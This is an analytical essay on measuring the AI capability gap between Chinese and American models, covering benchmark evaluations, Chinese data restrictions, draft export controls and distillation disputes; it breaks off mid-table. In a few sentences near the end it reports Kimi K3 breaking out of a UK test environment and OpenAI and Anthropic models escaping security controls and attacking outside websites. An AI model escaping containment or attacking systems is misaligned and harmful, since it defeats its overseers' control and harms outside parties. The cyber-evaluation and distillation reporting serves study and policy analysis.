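A lag in months depends on how fast American models improve. If a Chinese model is 320 points behind, the lag is eight months when American models gain 40 points a month, but only five when they gain 64. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) describes a similar case on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard in June 2026. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching an American model only 3.4 months older, but the best American model had already reached 60. The lag in months is the better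 measure of how long an American lead lasts, while the gap in scores better shows its current size.

An overall score also hides large differences between fields. DeepSeek V4 Pro did slightly better than Opus 4.6 on all three of CAISI's mathematics benchmarks. Most of its deficit came from three other tests. It scored 46% to Opus 4.6's 63% on the abstract-reasoning puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, 44% to 60% on translating software between programming languages, and 32% to 46% on a set of hacking challenges. In an earlier evaluation by CAISI (2025), another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, narrowly beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test but scored 40% to GPT-5's 73.5% on a cyber test. That evaluation reported scores by test and did not convert them into an estimate of how far the model lagged.

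By July 2026 the gap seemed to have narrowed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of about six months. On cyber tasks it matched Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of about four months. But CAISI had changed its tests since May, so the fall in the overall lag from eight months to six can't be read as two months of Chinese progress. CAISI had dropped abstract reasoning, which made up a fifth of the earlier score and was one of DeepSeek's worst fields, and added a cyber benchmark on which GLM-5.2 did badly.

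### Why other estimates differ

The research institute Epoch AI found that, since January 2026, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models (which only their developers can run) by an average of four months. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. Epoch had earlier calculated a gap of three months and 7 points.

These figures look more exact than the scores behind them. Epoch scored the Chinese open model Kimi K2.6 at 151.6, with an uncertainty range of about 148 to 159, which includes GPT-5.5's score of 158.2. The average gap may be better known than any single score, because some errors probably affect all models alike. But a change from three months to four is too small to mean much.

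Epoch also compares open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones. In early 2026 this made little difference, because the best open models were Chinese and Chinese firms' closed models were no better. Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored 150.2, slightly below the open Kimi K2.6. But if Chinese labs stop openly releasing their best models, how far open models lag will no longer be a good guide to how far Chinese models lag.

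The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) measured only cyber skills and found that the leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched American models released 4 months before it, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one released 5 months before it. The institute also had the models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that task, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost 7 months older, and DeepSeek V4 Pro fell short of a weaker American model released 7 months before it. DeepSeek V4 Pro was therefore 5 months behind on short cyber tasks, more than 7 on the long one, and 8 on CAISI's mixture of fields.

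The measured gap depends at least as much on whether developers could have seen the test questions as on which skill is tested. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, measures how long open models took to match closed models' earlier scores on 17 benchmarks. The delay was 4 to 6 months on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the eight private ones. Open models probably catch up faster on public benchmarks because some developers train on the questions, on purpose or by accident, or tune their models to do well on that kind of test.

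But private tests can also exaggerate the gap. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse. This problem is less likely to have affected CAISI's results, because it ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own rented servers with the developer's recommended settings. It also checked for errors by reproducing the developer's score on a public science test.

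The leaderboards show how much the choice of tests can matter. In September 2026 the best open model was three points behind the leader on the Artificial Analysis index, according to a Mozilla report on open-source AI. At the end of October, Artificial Analysis rebuilt the index and put 60% of its weight on tests with private questions or hidden answers. According to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), the gap between open and closed models grew from 3 points to 12. The 12-point figure counted Kimi K3.1 Pro as open, although Moonshot had not yet released its weights. The best model that people could download was 26 points behind. The new index also gave more weight to long practical tasks, so the secrecy of the tests explains only part of the change.

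Some leaderboard gaps look small because the best models are close to the maximum score. Bloomberg Intelligence's 3% gap, for example, comes from LiveBench scores of 81.1 for the DeepSeek model and 83.4 for Anthropic's. If those scores are percentages of questions answered correctly, the DeepSeek model got 14% more questions wrong. The Straits Times adds that only three of the top 15 models on that leaderboard were Chinese.

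The main estimates of the lag are listed below. For GLM-5.2, the lag is measured from the release dates of the American models that CAISI found comparable.

| Source | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, five fields | About 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models, overall | About 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models, cyber only | About 4 |
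| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models, combined index | 4 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Two Chinese open models and closed models, cyber only | 4 to 7 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Open and closed models, public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Open and closed models, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |

### Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a much larger model than its Chinese competitors' recent releases. Artificial Analysis soon ranked it behind only two American models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reported that analysts hadn't expected such a strong Chinese model until early 2027. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that it had overturned the conventional belief that China lagged by six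 to eight months. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce newsletter that quoted him put his conclusion in its headline, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*.

A week after the release, the British and American institutes published a joint cyber test, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The main results were these:

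| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in the 32-step network attack | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Score for turning known flaws in Chrome into working attacks | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Flaws on which the model gained full control, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The 76% comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven.

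The institutes called these results preliminary. They could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, so Kimi K3's overall cyber score is based on the Chrome benchmark alone. They also switched off the safeguards that stop the public versions of the American models from helping with attacks. This was the right way to compare the models' capabilities, but an ordinary user would get less help from the American models than the table suggests.

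Both verdicts on Kimi K3 could be correct, because they were about different skills. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Moonshot's competitor Anthropic, thought that Moonshot might have tuned the model to benchmarks in a way that made it less reliable elsewhere (*Import AI 465*). But two results don't fit the explanation that leaderboards overrated the model because developers can practise on public questions. On a fully private test of office work, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Kimi K3 1,543 points, just behind Fable 5's 1,574 and well ahead of Claude Opus 4.8's 1,347. And the Chrome benchmark on which it did so badly is public.

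The Decoder offers another explanation, *distillation*, which means training a model on a better model's answers. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Fable's public answers would have seen few examples of advanced hacking. It might then come close to Fable on office work and programming but remain weak at hacking. The results fit this explanation, but a laboratory that simply spent less effort on hacking would get the same results.

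Other evidence comes from outside the benchmarks. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) recalled that nobody had used DeepSeek's famous R1 model of January 2025 for economically valuable work, but they thought Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic rich.

Kimi K3 cast more doubt on forecasts than on the measured lags. CAISI had described a model released in April, and the UK institute had warned that its figures couldn't predict whether open models would match the latest American jumps in cyber skill. Readers turned these measurements into a forecast by assuming that the next Chinese model would lag as much as the last. A single large release can change the lag in general ability without changing it in a particular field.

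Later cyber results were less favourable to the Chinese models. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 at the level of closed models from six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The meaning of these figures can change as they spread. In late November, Tom's Hardware described the cyber lag as a "six-to-seven-month gap in intelligence". Its headline figure of nine months was an estimate of how far Chinese models could fall behind if American efforts to prevent distillation worked. A reader in Beijing or Washington could easily mistake either figure for a measurement of general ability.

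### Can readers trust an official tester?

CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which also writes the export rules for AI chips. It could therefore be accused of wanting to find Chinese models weak, since a large gap suggests that the rules are working. CAISI also wrote some of the tests itself, and outsiders can't check the questions on the private ones. A Chinese reader would have another reason for suspicion because the 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking measured how often the model repeated Communist Party talking points, which may matter to a buyer but isn't a measure of capability.

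CAISI's main defence is that it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it couldn't drop the ones on which DeepSeek did well. This is a good answer to the suspicion that it picked results afterwards, but a tester could still choose benchmarks it expected to favour American models. Some of CAISI's other choices favoured the Chinese side. When it tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used a prompt from the developer, Z.ai, and the scores would have been 5 to 10% lower without it. It also reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

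The best reason to believe CAISI's estimate is that others with different interests got similar ones. The WeirdML group found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks, which is if anything longer than CAISI's estimate. The British institute's numbers for cyber skills are also close to CAISI's, although the two institutes work together, so they aren't fully independent.

It's also unclear whether a small or a large gap would suit an American official, since either can be used to argue for export controls. Unofficial estimators have interests as well. Tom's Hardware reports in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* that Mozilla, which promotes open models, estimated their lag at 4.4 months. Mozilla's chief technology officer described its report as partly advocacy.

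### What public tests can't see

All these lags are based on release dates and leave out unreleased models. If American firms hold their models back for three months on average and Chinese firms for one, the true lag is two months longer than the published one. Governments can also distort the published lag. Fortune reports that the US government temporarily put export controls on two of Anthropic's models and at first told OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners. Each month that such a restriction delays an American model shortens the published Chinese lag by a month, even if nothing has changed in China.

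Outsiders also struggle to estimate how much computing power Chinese developers use. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about 6 × 10²⁴ calculations to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. That is about one eighty-sixth of its figure for the American model Grok 4, which it admits is speculative. It gives no estimate for the Chinese models GLM-5, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6, which came out in the following months. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which American export controls cover. If he was right, a company could hide how it trained a model even when it was about to give that model away.

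Qian thinks gaps in knowledge like these matter more in Washington than the measured lag does. People who accept that China trails on benchmarks still worry about a secret advantage that benchmarks miss, and they often point to China's electricity supply, which is about twice America's. Qian answers that electricity is of little use without advanced chips, and that China is far behind in those. This is a good argument against the worry about electricity, but it can't rule out other hidden advantages.

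Leaderboards don't cover military AI. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have studied it through the Chinese army's procurement notices, which announce what the army is buying. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy examined nearly 350 AI-related contracts from 2020 and estimated that the army spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. Such notices show what the army wants and who supplies it, but not whether the equipment works, and they presumably omit classified purchases. These contracts also predate the current generation of AI models.

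Chinese experts themselves have doubts about the army's progress. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, CSET, 2024) reviews dozens of Chinese-language journal articles in which defence specialists describe technical problems that could stop the army from making good use of AI. These articles are valuable evidence because they weren't written to reassure Americans, though specialists who want bigger budgets have a reason to dwell on problems.

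### Could China hide a large AI project?

A secret project to train a frontier model would need many chips and a lot of electricity, so it would be harder to hide than a germ laboratory. A project that used only Chinese chips would be even harder to hide, because it would need many more chips, and more buildings and power to run them. Based on the specifications in Tom's Hardware, one of Nvidia's Rubin chips is roughly 17 to 25 times as fast as Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT.

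Chinese companies have rented computing power from data centres elsewhere in Asia, so a satellite photograph of China would not show the machines they used. The owner of a data centre may know who the customer is but not what the customer is training.

The chance of detecting a secret project depends on how many separate sources an estimator has. As an invented example, suppose there are five, such as satellite images, electricity use, chip purchases, job advertisements and informants, and each has a 20% chance per year of revealing the project. If they are independent, the estimator has a 67% chance of finding it within a year and 89% within two. If the target closes two of the sources, the chance within a year falls to 49%. An estimator that publishes details revealing where it looked risks losing sources in this way. The real chance of detection could be lower than these figures, because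 one good cover story could defeat several sources at once.

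## Secrecy in Chinese and American AI after published reports

In the spring of 2023 Beijing restricted foreign access to several kinds of Chinese data, possibly because American researchers had published what they found in it. Since then, parts of the AI industry in both China and the United States have become more secretive, but sanctions, fear of misuse and commercial rivalry could each explain much of the change.

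### The data restrictions of 2023

In March 2023 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, told data companies to limit overseas access to company registrations, patents, procurement documents, academic journals and official statistical yearbooks. On 7 May Lingling Wei reported in the Wall Street Journal that American think-tank studies had helped prompt the restrictions. Her unnamed sources said the effort to restrict databases "began in earnest" after reports based on public information alarmed senior Chinese officials. Schneider and Zhang (2023) reprinted long passages from her article in *China's Data Crackdown + ChatGPT Crime*.

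Her sources mentioned three pieces of work in particular. CSET's *Silicon Twist* examined how the Chinese army obtained advanced chips designed by American companies. According to BNN Bloomberg, the paper analysed thousands of purchasing records and described how the US government could cut off the supply. CSET's *Chinese Talent Program Tracker* catalogued Chinese schemes for recruiting scholars and students. The oldest was testimony about the Chinese army and AI, which Elsa Kania of CNAS gave to the USCC in 2019.

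The restrictions did cover sources that these studies had used. *Silicon Twist* relied on procurement records, and CSET had also used CNKI, a large database of Chinese academic journals. In March, CSET and many other organisations and university libraries learned that their access to CNKI would change. But officials also restricted statistical yearbooks, and foreign subscribers had trouble renewing their access to Wind, a provider of economic data. Neither has much to do with military AI. Wei herself described the database restrictions as part of a wider campaign to control how foreigners talk about China.

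The claim that the studies prompted the restrictions comes from people who had spoken to Chinese officials, and CSET's spokeswoman said the centre had no insight into the cause. Kania's testimony was almost four years old by then. investingLive, summarising an earlier Wall Street Journal story, mentioned China's newly expanded anti-espionage law as background. The legislature passed that law in late April, too late to explain an instruction from March, so both may have come from the same worry about foreign influence. A researcher quoted in The China Project's *Cut off from China’s data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023) said research conditions in China had been worsening since before the pandemic.

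Even if the studies did matter, Chinese officials may have minded Washington's use of the data more than the exposure itself. Some told Wei that think tanks were mining Chinese data to justify a hard line, such as tighter limits on high-tech sales to China. *Silicon Twist* came out in June 2022, and the United States restricted sales of AI chips that October. Officials in Beijing could easily have connected the two, whether or not the report influenced the decision. Zhang observed that the refusal to renew contracts mainly affected American think tanks and consultancies that Beijing considered unfriendly. That suggests a concern with American policy, since a government that simply wanted privacy would have had the same reason to shut out everyone. However, some information also disappeared from the open web, which affected researchers in every country.

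The restrictions made research harder but did not stop it. CSET researchers later analysed thousands of the Chinese army's procurement notices from 2023 and 2024. Schneider had expected that researchers would still find material, because the Chinese state has to circulate information widely at home to govern. For instance, an army has to tell companies what it wants to buy if it wants them to bid for its contracts. He also knew of underground services that supplied CNKI articles.

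Chinese AI companies kept releasing models that anyone could download and test. The 2023 instruction covered records about companies, research and government purchases, but not the models. Outsiders therefore found it harder to learn about the Chinese army and its suppliers, while learning more about Chinese commercial AI. Whether China became more secretive in these years depends on which of the two is being considered.

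CSET researchers argued in Time that China had made a strategic mistake by closing off its data. They expected that, with less evidence available, American policy would depend more on people whose job is to prepare for the worst and on people with strong opinions and little evidence. Washington might then overspend on countering exaggerated threats or cut economic ties without good reason. They cited the 100,000 aluminium tubes that Iraq reportedly acquired before the 2003 war, which the United States mistook for evidence of a nuclear programme. CNAS also warned that less information would make miscalculation more likely. Schneider thought the restrictions might also deter investors. Another contributor to his newsletter thought they might push American policymakers to get better at collecting public information about China.

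These researchers had just lost access to data they used, so they had an interest in calling the closure a mistake. Their argument also assumes that Americans do more to counter China when it looks stronger. Chinese officials had good reason to expect that response after the October 2022 chip controls. But they may have judged that accurate studies such as *Silicon Twist* did them more harm than vague exaggerations, because Washington can use an accurate study to decide which sales to block.

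### Supercomputers, chip teardowns and travel

China has also stopped submitting its fastest computers to the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's most powerful supercomputers. The organisers rely on owners to run a standard test and send in the result, so a country can hide a machine by not taking part. Chinese machines held first place from 2013 until 2018. Since about 2021, foreign experts have believed that China has at least two faster machines that it has never submitted.

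American sanctions look like the main cause of China's withdrawal from the supercomputer ranking, since a high rank alone had not made it stop. In 2015, when a Chinese machine was in first place, the United States restricted sales to four Chinese supercomputing institutions, including the one that housed it. The next year China submitted a new winner, built with Chinese processors. It stopped only after further American restrictions in 2019 and 2021, which also covered Chinese designers of supercomputer chips. By then, a published result could help American officials choose targets by showing which Chinese chips worked well and who had made them. The secrecy was also incomplete, and in 2021 Chinese scientists won a major computing prize for a calculation on one of the unlisted machines.

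The Chinese government has directly penalised one estimator, TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to find out how they work and who made them. In 2023 TechInsights found an unexpectedly advanced Chinese-made processor in a Huawei phone, and it later found foreign-made parts in Huawei's AI chips despite American export controls. On 9 October 2025 the Chinese commerce ministry put the company on its unreliable entity list, which barred Chinese organisations and individuals from doing business with it or giving it information.

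The ministry listed more than a dozen foreign organisations that day, many of them in the arms business. Ten days earlier, the United States had extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of Chinese companies it had already listed. The trade dispute probably explains why the ministry acted in October, but it chose TechInsights because of the teardowns. The effects of exposure are again hard to separate from those of sanctions, because a foreign part in a Huawei chip matters mainly if sanctions ban its sale. The listing mostly discourages people in China from helping TechInsights. It does little to hide finished products, which the company can still buy abroad.

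Early in 2025, soon after DeepSeek's R1 model made Chinese AI famous, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Officials reportedly feared that travellers would give away secrets, or that the United States might detain someone as a bargaining chip. They reportedly had in mind Meng Wanzhou, a Huawei executive whom Canada arrested at American request in 2018. Neither fear required a foreign estimate of Chinese AI. The risk of arrest depended on American law enforcement, and Beijing could see from DeepSeek's own success how much its researchers knew, though a foreign ranking could have added to that impression.

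### The draft export controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed new export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The ministries would ban exports of six, including AI that writes malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, and models trained on what the government classifies as core data. Exporters of the other 17 would need a licence.

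The licensed technologies include the core of a large AI model, meaning its weights, source code and architecture. A model would need to meet only one of three tests to be covered:

| Test | Threshold | Chinese models that met it in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | 10²⁶ operations or more | None |
| Size | 2 trillion parameters or more | Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 |
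| Ranking | Global top ten at the time of export | Depends on the ranking |

ChinaTalk (2026) took the first two answers from Epoch AI's data. The largest Chinese training runs had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the computing threshold. Chinese developers are short of computing power, so they often build very large models that use only a small part of their parameters for any one task. Such a model can exceed the size threshold long before its developer has enough chips to reach the computing threshold. The size threshold will probably cover many more models soon. DeepSeek and Z.ai already had models of around a trillion parameters, and Alibaba announced plans in September for models of 5 to 10 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

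The draft leaves considerable room for openness. Foreigners could still use a covered model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the developer's servers. A company would need a licence to install the model on infrastructure abroad. Already public technology would be exempt. The ministry promised open-source releases automatic licensing, which Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* describes as letting exports proceed upon registration.

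Under the draft, Chinese companies could still give away their best models, but the ministry would hear about each release in advance and could later make approval harder. CNAS saw a potential shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open-weight models. In the short run, though, the draft could encourage open releases. ChinaTalk pointed out that a developer with a very large model has a reason to release it before the rules become final, because public technology would be exempt.

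A registration requirement took effect immediately, on 16 October. Exporters of any technology on the proposed list must now register before transferring ownership abroad, licensing it to a foreign user or letting a foreigner take control of it. According to ChinaTalk, no earlier revision of the catalogue included this requirement. The form also has a space for exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thought might refer to open-source releases.

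Registration did not stop such releases in the first week. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* repeats a 22 October report by the state broadcaster that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. The broadcaster had an interest in reassuring the industry, and the case doesn't show how the ministry would treat a model it wanted to keep in China.

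### How a high ranking could trigger a restriction

The ranking test would give public estimates a formal role in Chinese secrecy. According to ChinaTalk, a model would count as world-leading if it ranked in the global top ten in evaluations by mainstream Chinese or foreign testing organisations, or by large industrial platforms. The ranking could be for overall performance, skill at a particular kind of work, worldwide use, safety or training efficiency. The draft also allows other measures and doesn't name any ranking body. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) adds that the ranking at the time of export would be the one that counts.

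A foreign tester could therefore bring a Chinese model under Chinese controls by scoring it highly. In October 2026 this mattered most to developers such as DeepSeek, because only the ranking test could apply to their models, which were too small to meet the size test and had used too little computing power to meet the computing test.

A model that appears in many rankings is more likely to reach the top ten in at least one of them. A model with a 10% chance of making the top ten in each of 20 independent rankings would have an 88% chance of making at least one. Real rankings often agree, so the true chance would be lower, but a top-ten place in a narrow ranking for one kind of task could still be enough. The ministry would then have wide discretion over which rankings to count.

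A developer that wanted to avoid the licence could submit its models to fewer tests, promote them less or publish lower scores. Open release limits this strategy, because anyone with the weights can run the tests. A developer could also wait for its model's rank to fall. A model that ranks eighth in October may rank fifteenth by January. If only the rank at the time of export counts, the developer could then release the weights without a licence, provided the model was below the other two thresholds. Outsiders would see the model later and might conclude that China was further behind than it was.

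An unreleased model usually has no public ranking, so it is unclear how the test would apply to a developer that publishes the weights on the day it releases the model. The test works better when a developer first offers the model through its own service and publishes the weights later. Artificial Analysis, for example, ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro before Moonshot had published its weights. Under the draft, a company in Moonshot's position might learn from a foreign leaderboard that it needed a licence to publish the weights.

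How much developers would change their behaviour depends on whether the ministry keeps its promise of automatic licensing. If it approves every open-source release within days, a high ranking will mean some paperwork for a company and hardly affect secrecy. The ranking would matter much more if the ministry began to refuse or delay licences for leading models. A company that looked weak would also lose users, so most companies would probably choose the high ranking as long as licences remained easy to get.

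### Why Beijing proposed the controls

The commerce ministry's stated reason was misuse. In an English statement and in the Chinese answers that IT之家 reprinted on the day of the announcement, the ministry warned that non-state groups could use AI to attack infrastructure, defence companies and government systems. The concern is believable. According to Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Misuse explains the proposed bans on malicious code, but it doesn't explain why a licence should depend on worldwide use or on training efficiency, which doesn't itself make a model more dangerous.

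Those criteria make more sense if Beijing wants to keep valuable technology from its competitors. ChinaTalk reads the controls on models and chip designs as mainly a way to protect intellectual property, and quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi Jinping said that such protection "weighs on national security". Chinese analysts in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) said that China had changed from an importer of technology into both an importer and an exporter, and now had to prevent core technologies from leaking. This explanation is weakened by the fact that a company that publishes its weights has already given away much of its intellectual property, and the draft would make publishing them easy. But the company can still keep its training data and code private, and the draft would cover training methods.

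The draft's new registration requirement covers any change that puts a foreigner in control of Chinese technology. It is probably a response to Meta's agreement in December 2025 to buy Manus, a Chinese developer of AI agents that had moved to Singapore. The commerce ministry reviewed the deal, and a security review led by China's economic planning agency then forced its reversal. ChinaTalk concludes that officials could use the export rules to block a similar sale in future, even if the company had moved abroad. Beijing responded similarly in 2020, when it added algorithms to the same catalogue after the Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless it sold its American business.

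American controls may have served as a precedent. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two AI models, according to a trade bulletin from the Shenzhen city government. A later issue reported that by early July the department had withdrawn its export-control order on Anthropic's main models. Chinese officials thus knew about the American order within days. In October China's commerce ministry defended its own draft by saying that all the major economies had imposed export controls in these fields and that China had followed international practice. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations also comes from the United States, where it appeared in a 2023 order by President Biden and a rule withdrawn in May 2025, and it remains in a California law.

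The American order in June could have made a Chinese control easier to defend, but the Chinese draft differs from it. The order barred foreigners from using the models at all, while the draft would let them use models in the licensed category through an API and would restrict only the transfer of the underlying technology. The ministry also denied targeting any particular country.

There is little sign that a particular estimate led to the draft, compared with the evidence for these motives. Eleven days before the announcement, Bloomberg Intelligence had estimated that the best Chinese models were only 3% behind their American rivals. But the ministry said it had already organised assessments by research institutes and industry groups and consulted the main companies. That work, which included setting technical thresholds for dozens of technologies, must have begun well before 5 October.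 The announcement also added 12 solar technologies and five in biomedicine, which AI leaderboards cannot explain.

A gradual influence on Beijing is more plausible. Over the summer, Kimi K3 and other models convinced many people that Chinese AI was close to the frontier. Charles Li, an analyst at the security company TeamT5, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly saw the cyber skills of Chinese models as strategic assets because those models had reportedly narrowed the gap with American ones. Ryan Etzcorn of Ankura China Advisors noted that the draft covered industries in which China has a growing edge. Both are outside analysts inferring Beijing's motive. The ministry could also have judged Chinese models' progress from domestic tests, which the draft would accept alongside foreign ones. Public rankings would therefore affect which models needed a licence, but Beijing would probably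 have proposed controls without them.

### After the consultation

The consultation closed on 15 November 2026. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the rules as a proposal on 3 December. A guide to the draft by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), warned companies that they already had to register but could not yet rely on the promised exemptions. Separate Chinese controls on exports of robots and their parts were due to start on 29 December, according to UA.News' *China to restrict exports of robots and components from December 29* (2026).

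The day after the consultation closed, Alibaba launched its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, without publishing its weights. According to *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026), the model has 2.4 trillion parameters, enough to meet the size test. The Straits Times reported in *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* that Alibaba claimed the model scored near the top of coding benchmarks and beat Claude Fable 5.1. If independent testers confirmed this, Qwen4-Max might meet the ranking test too.

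Alibaba could have expected automatic permission for an open release under the draft, and it had other reasons to keep the weights private. It could earn more by selling access through its own service, which the draft would leave uncontrolled, than by giving the model away. It had also kept Qwen 3.6 Max closed earlier in the year, before the ministries announced anything. Given the timing, uncertainty about the final rules may have made Alibaba more cautious, but nothing it said publicly confirms that. It promised to release the weights of smaller versions of the model, which outsiders could test, but those tests would not show how good its best system was.

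Chinese developers also began removing dangerous skills from the models they released. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before launching it in November, and that Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Ding and Anderson link these changes to the proposed export ban and other government signals. In early November the economic planning agency said it was speeding up work on safety standards for AI developers.

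A public test may have contributed to Moonshot's decision to make its next flagship less capable of attacks. Its Kimi K3 model had broken out of a test environment at the UK AI Security Institute, and researchers said at the time that the model lacked cybersecurity controls. If the finding influenced Moonshot, it did so by showing that the model was dangerous, whereas most estimates in this debate are about who is ahead. But the attacks that CrowdStrike reported and the draft ban on malicious code came in the same few months, and either could have been enough to prompt the decision. Z.ai had reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 before releasing it in August, two months before the draft, so some companies were already worried.

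These changes will make it harder to estimate Chinese cyber capabilities. A model may fail a hacking test because its developer can't build a better one or because the developer removed hacking material from its training data, and testers can't tell which from the score. If Chinese developers remove more hacking skills from their models over time, the published estimates of their cyber lag could grow even while their private knowledge of hacking improves. British and American testers have a similar problem with the safeguards on American models, but they can ask the American companies to switch those off.

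### American firms and the copying of their models

American companies have restricted access to their models partly because they believe Chinese competitors copy them. In February 2026, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was still distilling American models. Later that month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

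That comes to about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach. Limits on each account would do little to stop the copying, so the companies have to work out which accounts belong together and who runs them. Anthropic said it had built systems to detect patterns typical of distillation, tightened its checks on the kinds of account that copiers often used, and shared what it found with other AI companies and cloud providers. It was also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training a rival model without making them worse for ordinary customers.

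American firms were already keeping more to themselves before the February accusations. OpenAI has hidden the full reasoning of its models from users since September 2024, and gave competition as one of its reasons. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped selling to companies with majority Chinese ownership. The February findings gave American firms a stronger public case for continuing such limits.

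Concern about copying is also different from a reaction to a foreign estimate. The companies say they found the evidence in their own records of who was querying their models. A narrow published gap may still have made them look harder, since a competitor only a few months behind is a greater threat. Anthropic also had a political use for its findings. It argued that distillation made Chinese progress look more independent than it was, and that this strengthened the case for chip controls. Its figures therefore warrant some caution, although a company would hardly want to publicize that thousands of fraudulent accounts had got past its defences.

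Fear of cyberattacks has led to tighter limits than fear of copying. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations, for defensive work. According to Ding and Anderson, American companies had been restricting their most capable cyber systems for months before Chinese developers began to weaken theirs. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that some of their models had escaped security controls and attacked outside websites. The companies would have had good reason to restrict these systems even without Chinese competitors. The June export order added a further limit, but the government imposed it, so it wasn't a decision by the companies to be more secretive.

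Measures against copying can also hinder honest attempts to estimate a model's capabilities. A research group testing a model sends it thousands of similar questions in a short time, often through several accounts, and a detection system could mistake this for distillation. Large institutes can arrange access with the developer, but this may be harder for small groups and foreign universities, which provide many of the independent results that readers can use to check official estimates.

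## The pace of AI development after published estimates

If published estimates strongly affected the pace of AI development, the best models should have started improving faster or more slowly soon after an important estimate appeared. Four dates allow a rough check. DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, which led many outsiders to revise their estimates of Chinese AI. CAISI published its first report on DeepSeek at the end of September 2025 and its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, which prompted another round of revisions.

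### Scores around the four dates

Epoch AI's capability index is the most useful record of pace, and most of its scores are accurate to within 2 or 3 points. The table shows each country's best score on the four dates, using 1 May for the second CAISI report.

| Date | Event | Best American score | Best Chinese score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | 142.7 | 139.7 | 3.0 |
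| 30 September 2025 | CAISI's first DeepSeek report | 150.0 | 145.0 | 5.0 |
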